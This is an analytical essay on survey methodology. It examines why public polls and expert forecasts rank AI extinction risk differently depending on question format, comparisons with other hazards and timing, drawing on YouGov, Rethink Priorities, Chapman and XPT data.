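About 90% of Elsey and Moss's respondents named exactly three causes, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average from a list. With more answers per person, we'd expect most causes to get higher percentages in Elsey and Moss's survey. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids did, but AI got a lower one. It made up roughly 8% or 9% of all the picks from YouGov's list but only about 3% of the causes people named themselves.

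Nuclear war also came out lower when people had no list to choose from, but this could be because of how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "World War Three" as war in general, even if the person was thinking of nuclear weapons. When they combined war with weapons of mass destruction, the total was 75%, ahead of climate change and other environmental problems at 65%. When they kept the two separate, climate change came first.

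Elsey and Moss offer two guesses about why people pick AI more often when it is on a list. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly, in which case seeing it on a list would reassure them that it is an acceptable answer.

Some evidence supports the first guess. In a separate question reported with YouGov's 2023 results, only 17% of Britons said that when they think about AI, they think first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% think first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. If most people don't usually connect AI with extinction, few will probably think of AI when asked about extinction.

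The evidence on whether embarrassment affects people's answers is harder to interpret. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans what share of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, because people who are reluctant to admit an opinion might still be honest about how common it is. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who expressed this view themselves. Some people could have been hiding their concern, but respondents might also have overestimated how worried others were. Rethink Priorities also notes that embarrassment may lead some people to exaggerate their concern to avoid seeming naive.

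Pollsters could test the two guesses by randomly varying what comes before a free-recall question. One version could say that people give all sorts of answers and that none is silly. Another could follow an unrelated question that mentions AI. If people leave out AI because they are embarrassed, the reassurance should increase mentions of it. If they just don't think of it, the reminder should have a larger effect than the reassurance.

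Timing could also explain part of the difference. YouGov's 2023 survey followed the Center for AI Safety's widely reported statement on extinction, whereas Elsey and Moss asked their question more than a year later. Fewer people might also have picked AI from a list in 2024.

Elsey and Moss also cite earlier free-recall surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks. When asked for the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. The samples were much smaller than the British one, so the difference between the two countries may be due to chance. All three results are from 2024 or earlier, and more people would probably mention AI after the public warnings of September 2026.

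### How people can rate AI high and rank it low

In the April 2023 survey, the same people answered both kinds of question. An estimated 22% of US adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 4% picked it as the most likely cause. So at least 18% must have thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction without picking it as the most likely cause. Differences between samples can't explain the gap between the two figures.

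These people may have thought another cause was even more likely, so they weren't necessarily confused or insincere. A Rethink Priorities researcher pointed out in a comment on the survey that AI could be many people's second choice, and might then rank high if people rated each cause separately.

If half of Americans give AI at least a 15% chance of causing human extinction but only 4% rank it first, nearly half would have to think that some other cause is at least as likely as AI. Many Americans do seem to be that gloomy about the future. When YouGov asked 1,000 US adults to rate nine causes in April 2023, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end the human race and 67% said the same of world war, compared with 44% for AI.

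Some of the picks may be less sincere. The same Rethink Priorities researcher was struck by how much the answers varied with politics, with Democrats far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change. The researcher suspected that some people were signaling what everyone should worry about, or choosing what a good person on their side is supposed to, instead of thinking carefully about what could cause extinction.

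Political differences also show how one hazard can crowd out another. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 18% of Donald Trump voters picked AI, compared with 14% of Kamala Harris voters. But 60% of Harris voters picked climate change, compared with 12% of Trump voters. On the *Politico* poll's question about AI alone, more Harris voters (70%) than Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk. Perhaps Harris voters were at least as worried about AI as Trump voters but used their picks on other hazards.

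The 2025 difference between Republicans and Democrats in how often they picked AI is small enough to be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats ranked AI first. In Britain, Elsey and Moss found that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They suggest that relatively few of these voters named climate change, which left more of them to give a less obvious answer. Opinions may also have changed between the 2025 and 2026 polls because Trump had publicly played down the danger from AI.

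AI ranked even lower in a 2026 poll, although the poll asked about political issues instead of causes of extinction. Jain (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between May 29 and June 3 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. While 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. Voters who expected extinction from AI were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue.

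This is more puzzling than a low rank among causes of extinction, because someone who expects humanity to die out has an obvious reason to consider the subject important. But a person can care a great deal about AI and still list the cost of living and health care first, especially if they think extinction is decades away or don't believe any politician could prevent it. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" therefore goes too far.

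### Comparing surveys that differ in several ways

As with the 15% and the 4%, subtracting one of these results from another can't isolate the effect of comparison:

| Survey | How people judged AI | Time limit | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Alone, in words | 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| US, April 2023 (YouGov) | Rated among nine causes | None | 44% at least somewhat likely |
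| US, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | One pick from a list | None | 4% |
| US, June 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | Alone, as a percentage | 2100 | Median of 15% |
| Britain, 2023 (YouGov) | Up to three picks from a list | None | 17% |
| Britain, 2024 (Elsey and Moss) | Three causes from memory | 100 years | 9% |
| US, August 2025 (YouGov) | Up to three picks from a list | None | 16% |
| US, September 2026 (Public First) | Alone, in words | None reported | 63% at least a moderate risk |

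Such a subtraction can be misleading because the result depends on which rows are used. The surveys in the first two rows both asked Americans in April 2023 to answer in words. AI got 22% when people judged it alone and 44% when they judged it among nine causes, so judging it alongside other causes seems to have doubled the share who took the risk seriously. Using the 4% in the third row instead of the 44% suggests that it cut that share by more than four fifths.

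Neither conclusion is justified. Rethink Priorities limited its question to 50 years, whereas YouGov set no time limit. "Somewhat likely" may also be easier to agree with than "moderately likely". The 4% comes from a question that asked for a single choice instead of ratings. One survey named five causes and the other nine, which could matter because people's answers can depend on how the possibilities are divided up (partition dependence). The 15% might have been far lower if people had answered in the form "1 in X".

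The two April questions from Rethink Priorities come closest to a fair test, since the same people answered both at the same time. But having people pick one hazard doesn't show how likely they thought AI extinction was once they had the others in view. 4% might have picked AI whether people's estimates rose, fell or stayed the same.

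## Worry and priority when AI is rated against other hazards

Someone who is "very worried" about AI in one survey and "somewhat worried" in another may not have changed their mind. Unlike a probability, which means the same thing whatever else is in the survey, "very worried" has no fixed meaning. People have to decide how much worry counts as "very", and they often do this by comparing one thing with another.

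Two YouGov polls from April 2023 found almost the same level of worry about extinction from AI whether people rated it alone or with eight other threats. These polls are the closest thing to a test of whether comparison changes worry about AI. They found little difference even though experiments on prices and punishments give good reason to expect comparison to affect worry more directly than it affects judgments of likelihood.

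### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Students who saw only one would pay an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary or $20 for the larger. The $4 difference could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two ways of asking was too large to be explained by chance.

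The evaluability hypothesis explains this result and the salary study with the KY programmers in the same way. A torn cover is easy to judge alone, but the number of entries is hard to judge without another dictionary to compare. To check this explanation in the salary study, Hsee asked students who had seen one candidate whether they had any idea how good the candidate's grades and experience were. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), their answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Hsee could also make the reversal appear or disappear by changing how easy the qualities were to judge.

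When each student judged only one option, the preference for the known bag disappeared in Fox and Tversky's study, while the preference between dictionaries reversed in Hsee's. If people judge hazards the way Hsee's students judged dictionaries, their ranking of hazards could also reverse.

Pollsters could adapt Hsee's check by asking people whether they have any idea how high a 2% chance of extinction is. Most would probably say no. If so, they might base their worry on something easier to judge, such as how frightening the scenario sounds, and pay more attention to the odds once they see the odds of another hazard.

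### Worrying for a technology or for a catastrophe

People who judge a single item still compare it with something. In a later experiment by Hsee (1998), people rated a dinnerware set with 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. They favored the smaller set only when they judged the sets separately, presumably because they compared each one with an ordinary dinnerware set, which has no broken pieces.

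*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge a case by comparing it with others in the same category. Someone who reads about an unusually bad business fraud compares it with other frauds and is outraged, even if they consider other kinds of crime much worse. When they have to compare the fraud with a case of physical injury, their judgments can shift a great deal. The paper reports this pattern in the damages people would impose on wrongdoers and in how much they would pay to protect public goods such as the environment.

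Sunstein and colleagues report that people agree fairly well on how to rank cases of the same kind, but less well on how to rank cases of different kinds, because different harms may have no common measure. For example, the number of animals killed matters when people judge an oil spill but not a libel.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose someone's worry about AI is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. When a pollster asks about AI alone, this person thinks of other technologies, which worry them between 10 and 70. AI is five sixths of the way up that range, so they answer "very worried". When the pollster lists AI with catastrophes that worry them between 50 and 90, AI is only a quarter of the way up, so they answer "a little worried". They are equally worried about AI both times, but they rate it relative to technologies in the first case and catastrophes in the second.

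Other lists could have the opposite effect. On a list with credit card fraud, the flu and unemployment, extinction from AI might look like the worst hazard.

The prediction is also weaker if the question mentions extinction. People asked "How worried are you about AI?" can compare AI with smartphones. But "How worried are you that AI will end the human race?" describes a catastrophe, so people may compare AI with nuclear war even if they aren't shown a list that includes it.

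### Dread and novelty

Some hazards worry people more than their death tolls would suggest. Slovic and other psychologists asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as how new and how controllable they seemed, and found that two dimensions, dread and unknown risk, captured most of the differences. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many people at once. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Dread was more closely related than unknown risk was to how risky the public thought a hazard was and how strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

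Losing control of AI would presumably score high on both dread and novelty. Nuclear war also inspires dread, but people have known about nuclear weapons since 1945. If novelty adds to worry, AI should rank higher by worry than by likelihood, since familiarity bias may make nuclear war seem more likely.

Unlike nuclear war and pandemics, AI also has obvious benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) note in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* that research on technologies from nuclear energy to genetically modified food consistently shows that people often consider a technology safer if they think it more useful. Someone who finds a chatbot useful might therefore worry less about AI, while a pandemic has no similar benefit that could reduce their worry. This could lower AI's place on a list of catastrophes, though it should also lower people's worry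 when they rate AI alone.

### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

In its first poll that month, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and asked about no other cause of extinction. 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In a second poll, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about AI and eight other causes, and 18% were very concerned about AI and 28% somewhat concerned. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

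The polls differed in other ways, because YouGov had revised the questionnaire in response to criticism. In the first poll, just before the questions on extinction, people answered one question about AI surpassing human intelligence and another that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll dropped one of these questions and moved the other after the questions on extinction. It also let people call a cause impossible, as 10% did for AI, and didn't ask how concerned they were about it.

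If these changes had any effect, they should have reduced concern about AI. If the list had reduced it too, the second poll should have found clearly less concern than the first. It didn't, so either the effects were small or something else in the second poll raised concern, possibly the list itself or the questions about human extinction in general that came before it. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that a list of catastrophes makes AI seem much less worrying, although a sample of 1,000 could easily miss a drop of two or three points.

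Perhaps the list made little difference because both polls asked about the end of the human race. A list might matter more for a question about AI in general, but the two polls can't test this.

The second poll also shows how differently people rank hazards by concern and by likelihood:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
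| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 44–62% |
| Climate change | 52% | 44–62% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 44–62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The ranges follow from the likelihood ranking, which placed pandemics, climate change and asteroids below an act of God and above AI. AI ranked seventh for likelihood but fifth for concern. Fewer people were concerned about an asteroid than about AI, although an asteroid ranked higher for likelihood.

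This is what we'd expect if AI's novelty makes it more worrying. A simpler explanation for the asteroid is that the question had no time limit. People could think an asteroid will probably hit us eventually without worrying about it now, whereas they might expect trouble from AI within their lifetime.

YouGov's second poll also produced an apparent contradiction. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, without naming any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More people were then concerned about each of the top five causes, including 66% for nuclear weapons, although anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race has a reason to be concerned about it ending. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause may give people something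 definite to worry about.

Asking about a list of hazards can also help explain differences between groups. In the second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. The gap was about the same for extinction in general, at 62% and 29%. If YouGov had asked only about AI, the result might have looked like a special fear of AI among young people. Age made no difference to concern about nuclear weapons.

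### Three quarters concerned in 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 asked about AI on its own, not alongside other hazards. It found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The combined 73% who were very or somewhat concerned is far above YouGov's 46% in 2023.

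Much of the increase is probably real, given how far AI advanced in those three years and how many public warnings people had heard. But Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with, because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race. The difference between the two polls therefore doesn't measure how much concern grew.

People who worry about human survival may not be worried about losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which was more concerning, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This is also a comparison, but between two AI risks. It would be a mistake to cite the 73% as the share of Americans who fear that AI systems will turn against us.

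### AI among more than 90 fears

Chapman University in California runs an annual survey that asks Americans how afraid they are of more than 90 things, usually with a sample of 1,000 to 1,200 people (*What are Americans really afraid of?*, 2025). The researchers rank each fear by the share of respondents who are afraid or very afraid of it.

AI entered the top ten fears for the first time in the survey conducted in spring 2026 and published that October. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both ranked above climate change, cyberterrorism and not having enough money for the future. Austrian news agency pressetext's *Immer mehr Amerikaner fürchten sich vor KI* reports that more than half of respondents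 feared the political harm and almost half feared the economic harm.

The other AI fears in the coverage concern the environment, jobs and personal relationships. None is about extinction, so these results can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 73%. A person can fear that fake videos will swing an election without believing that AI could kill anyone.

The ranking counts how many people are afraid and doesn't measure how afraid they are. It therefore doesn't by itself show that people are more scared of AI than of a loved one getting a terminal diagnosis, as Tangermann (2026) concluded from it in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*. If 52 people in 100 are afraid of what AI will do to politics and 48 are terrified of losing a parent, AI ranks higher. Category-bound thinking could also contribute to the ranking, because people may rate AI's effect on politics against other political problems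 and a parent's illness against other family troubles, and mean different things by "afraid" each time.

Part of AI's rise may come from changes to the list. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), an alphabetical list of that year's fears, has only one entry under AI, the fear of AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2% reported. The 2026 survey asked about at least five effects of AI. If the questions on politics and the economy were new, AI could have entered the top ten without anyone becoming more afraid of it. Asking about several effects separately also makes it more likely that at least one will rank high.

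The comparison with climate change may also depend on wording. The 2025 list included "Climate Change Impacting Where I Live", which 41.5% feared. That item is about the respondent's own area, while the question about AI and politics covers the whole country, and people may be less afraid of climate change where they live than of climate change in general.

Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, also cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story", because many other fears had declined. Tangermann mentions air pollution and terrorist attacks as examples. Such declines can move another fear up the ranking.

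### Whether AI is still new

If novelty makes a hazard more worrying, people who use AI a lot should worry about it less. Marketplace reports that the 2026 Chapman survey found this pattern, but YouGov found the opposite in April 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious about everything.

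The two surveys asked about different harms, and a frequent user might be relaxed about AI's effect on the economy but worried about extinction. Frequent users were also an unusual group in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and many had probably followed the debate about AI's dangers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that by May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. AI looks less familiar when measured by daily chatbot use, which AP-NORC (2026) puts at 11% of adults in 2026, up from 6% in 2024.

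David Brancaccio, who covered the Chapman survey for Marketplace, couldn't tell whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who like technology both use AI more and fear it less. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people as they start using AI.

Using chatbots also doesn't make people familiar with the danger of losing control of AI, which may still seem new to most users.

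In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled a Harvard audience before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The 89 people in the main analysis also reported how much they had previously heard about arguments that AI could pose an existential risk. Before the talk, people who had heard more did not give clearly higher or lower estimates of the risk.

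After the event, the average estimate had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on what people had heard before:

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

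The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The danger was probably more familiar to them after an hour of discussion, yet they thought it more likely than before. This suggests that learning about a hazard won't necessarily reassure people; it depends on what they learn. It doesn't refute the idea that novelty increases worry, because the survey measured likelihood rather than worry and the main speaker was arguing that AI would kill everyone. Some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

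### "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, has a comparison built into it. Pollsters have put the same sentence to very different groups:

| Who was asked | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US public (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 US voters (YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
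| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

Kestin and Soares collected the voters' and undergraduates' figures to compare with their own. The range from 40% to 96% shows how much the answer depends on who is asked and when. Every group read the comparison with nuclear war, so the figures can't show how that comparison affects the answers.

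Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31% of a new sample disagreed with the statement, and that 36% of those who disagreed (about 11% of everyone surveyed) did so because they put other priorities first. Many objected to comparing AI with the other hazards in the statement, and one thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Another 22% of those who disagreed said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% compared with 28%), and climate change came up especially often even though the statement doesn't mention it.

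Rethink Priorities suggests that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash, but notes that people can reject the comparison and still consider AI a serious danger. People may also interpret "alongside" differently. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that governments should work on it too. Someone who wants a large program on AI safety but an even larger one on nuclear weapons would reject the comparison under the first reading and accept it under the last.

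An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing some people the statement without its ending, leaving only the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Others could read a version that explicitly ranks AI below nuclear war. If agreement is higher without the ending, the comparison reduces support for the statement. If agreement is lower, mentioning nuclear war probably helps people see how serious the claim is.

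AI safety measures tend to get high support when a poll asks about them without a comparison. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the US to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Yet only 6% of voters listed AI among their two top issues in Jain's poll a few months earlier. Both results can be accurate, because people can support almost any number of sensible policies. A politician should probably look at support for the policy when deciding whether to vote for a safety law, and at how voters rank AI among other issues when deciding what to campaign on.

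### Rating likelihood and impact separately

Worry can reflect either how likely a disaster seems or how bad it would be. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) therefore asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate both the likelihood and the impact of 18 harmful AI scenarios, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilization.

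Voters and experts both thought the existential scenarios much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and were more likely to want AI development slowed down. The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 the researchers contacted agreed to take part, so they may not be typical of the field.

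Separate ratings of likelihood and impact help show where voters and experts disagree. If they differ about likelihood, they need to discuss what could cause the disaster, and if they differ about impact, what would happen afterward.

Brauner and colleagues appear to contradict one of these findings. They had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rate 15 of 71 AI scenarios, and the experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did. But the scenarios included good outcomes, such as AI creating many jobs, as well as bad ones. The experts also saw less risk and more benefit. They may expect more change from AI than the public does, but less harm.

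Neither study asked about hazards other than AI. The end of civilization looks remote and enormous compared with a loss of privacy. If people compared it with nuclear war instead, its scale would hardly stand out, and they might pay more attention to how likely it is.

Researchers could combine the two approaches to test whether lists change what people mean by "worried". They could randomly assign people to rate AI alone or with nuclear war and pandemics, and ask everyone about likelihood, impact and worry. If the list lowered worry about AI but not its perceived likelihood or impact, people would probably be using the word differently. If perceived likelihood or impact also fell, the list would have changed how people judged the danger.

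## Expert estimates of AI risk and of other catastrophes

Experts who judged AI alongside other catastrophes gave a median chance of human extinction from AI this century of 5% in 2008 and 3% in 2022. Researchers who answered questions about AI alone in 2023 gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These figures are close, so considering other hazards may have little effect on experts' estimates. But the participants and the definition of the outcome differed between surveys, which could easily hide a real effect.

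AI has advanced greatly since experts made all of these estimates, so we can't use them to determine what experts think today. They are still useful for comparing ways of asking about risk.

### A conference survey from 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the medians:

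| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
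| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI ranked second to last as a likely cause of a million deaths but tied for first as a likely cause of extinction. The median for nuclear war fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, while the median for AI stayed at 5%. Participants seem to have thought that if AI killed a billion people, it would probably kill everyone. The same people could therefore rank nuclear war well above AI in a survey about disasters in general and well below it in a survey about extinction.

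AI tied with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, a technology that would build things molecule by molecule. The 2023 polls of the public did not list these weapons. Whoever writes a list of hazards decides what AI is compared with, and that choice reflects the worries of the time.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They expected several biases, including unpacking and availability effects. They also left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant zero. If 60 people gave a median of 5% and another 40 left the question blank because they saw no risk, the median for all 100 would be close to the lowest answers anyone wrote down. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried about them than other academics.

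### How the 2022 tournament worked

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had months to think instead of minutes. There were 169 of them, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but the same summary reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, 14 in biological risks and 13 in nuclear weapons. Others studied extinction risks in general.

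Everyone forecast the main risks, whatever their specialty. Karger described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Each person made forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They then revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers combined these teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued with each other and revised again.
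4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. They voted for the teammates who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and the organizers paid the winners cash prizes.

Rewarding accuracy was harder for forecasts about 2100, since nobody will know before then who was right. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and are scored on how accurately they do so. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes themselves, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

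Even if reciprocal scoring works on checkable questions, it may not work on extinction. People who know a community well can score highly by predicting its mistakes. In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another.

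### Estimates for each hazard

These are the final medians for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The expert figures come from specialists in each hazard, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
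|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The figures for pathogens are weaker than the rest. The organizers worried that a debate about how a pathogen could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. Just seven specialists answered the second survey, as Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

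As in 2008, the ranking depended on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives some of their reasons. A nuclear war between great powers would probably hit the Northern Hemisphere harder than the Southern, and some people live on remote islands or Arctic tundra that nobody would target. Forecasters also disagreed about the severity of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

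The ranking also depended on the date. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% versus 0.0001%), but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it by 2050. The change was even larger among the college graduates the institute surveyed at the same time. Their medians for 2030 were 1% for nuclear weapons and 0.001% for AI, but for 2100 both were 2%.

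Someone can consistently give different answers about whether nuclear weapons or AI is more dangerous if one answer is about this decade and the other is about this century. Many of the polls that asked the public to pick a likely cause of extinction set no time limit, so people who gave different answers may have had different periods in mind.

The ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk varied much less than the estimates did. In 2008, the median estimate for AI was five times the median for nuclear war. In 2022, the ratio was about five among superforecasters, and about five and a half between AI specialists' estimate for AI and nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear weapons. But the 2008 estimate for AI was 13 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate.

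This could mean that people who study these risks agree more about how the hazards compare than about how dangerous any of them is. It could also be partly a coincidence, and it isn't a general rule, since the college graduates' ratio was one. Hadshar also lists estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, a ratio of 100. Ord's definition includes anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential, which might raise his figure for AI more than his figure for nuclear war, because AI could take control without killing everyone.

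Participants also divided an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among these risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. But when they imagined a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes and had $50 billion to allocate, superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, so an extra dollar would do more good there even if nuclear risk deserved more in total. A pollster who asks which risk should be a priority could get either answer, depending on whether people think about additional spending or the total budget.

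### Four months of argument

Before discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Almost all the change in the forecasts came from the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters might have persuaded the experts, or that news of growing attention to AI safety might have reassured them. The change was statistically significant if we treat the forecasts as independent, but Karger doesn't put much weight on this because a lot else was going on at the time.

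Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI when the gap is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the experts' median was 100 times the superforecasters', although only seven experts gave an estimate. Karger points out that the right measure depends on the decision. In a calculation that multiplies the probability of an event by the loss it would cause, an eightfold disagreement about the probability changes the result eightfold. Someone who wants to keep every risk below 5% would care more about percentage points, because the experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe is above that limit and the superforecasters' 2.13% is below it.

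The tournament is some evidence against the idea that AI experts rate AI risk so highly because they spend their days thinking about AI and seldom compare it with anything else. The experts also estimated the risks from nuclear weapons and other hazards, and argued about them with people who were less worried about AI, yet a large gap remained between the two groups. But no group judged AI alone. Even the first private forecasts covered several hazards, so the later changes reflect discussion and news, not the effect of adding hazards to the questionnaire. Both groups might have given much higher or lower numbers if they had considered only AI.

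Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that so few participants changed their minds, since months of sharing evidence should have brought their views closer if they were all weighing it impartially. They think participants were probably looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

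The format may also be partly responsible. Participants met on an online platform, and the organizers didn't guide them toward their main points of disagreement. One participant who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten almost everything that wasn't in their notes. Another thought calls would have worked better than comment threads.

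A later project by the institute makes this explanation less convincing. In it, 22 people with very different views on AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on that one subject. The worried group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but they barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best single question they found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

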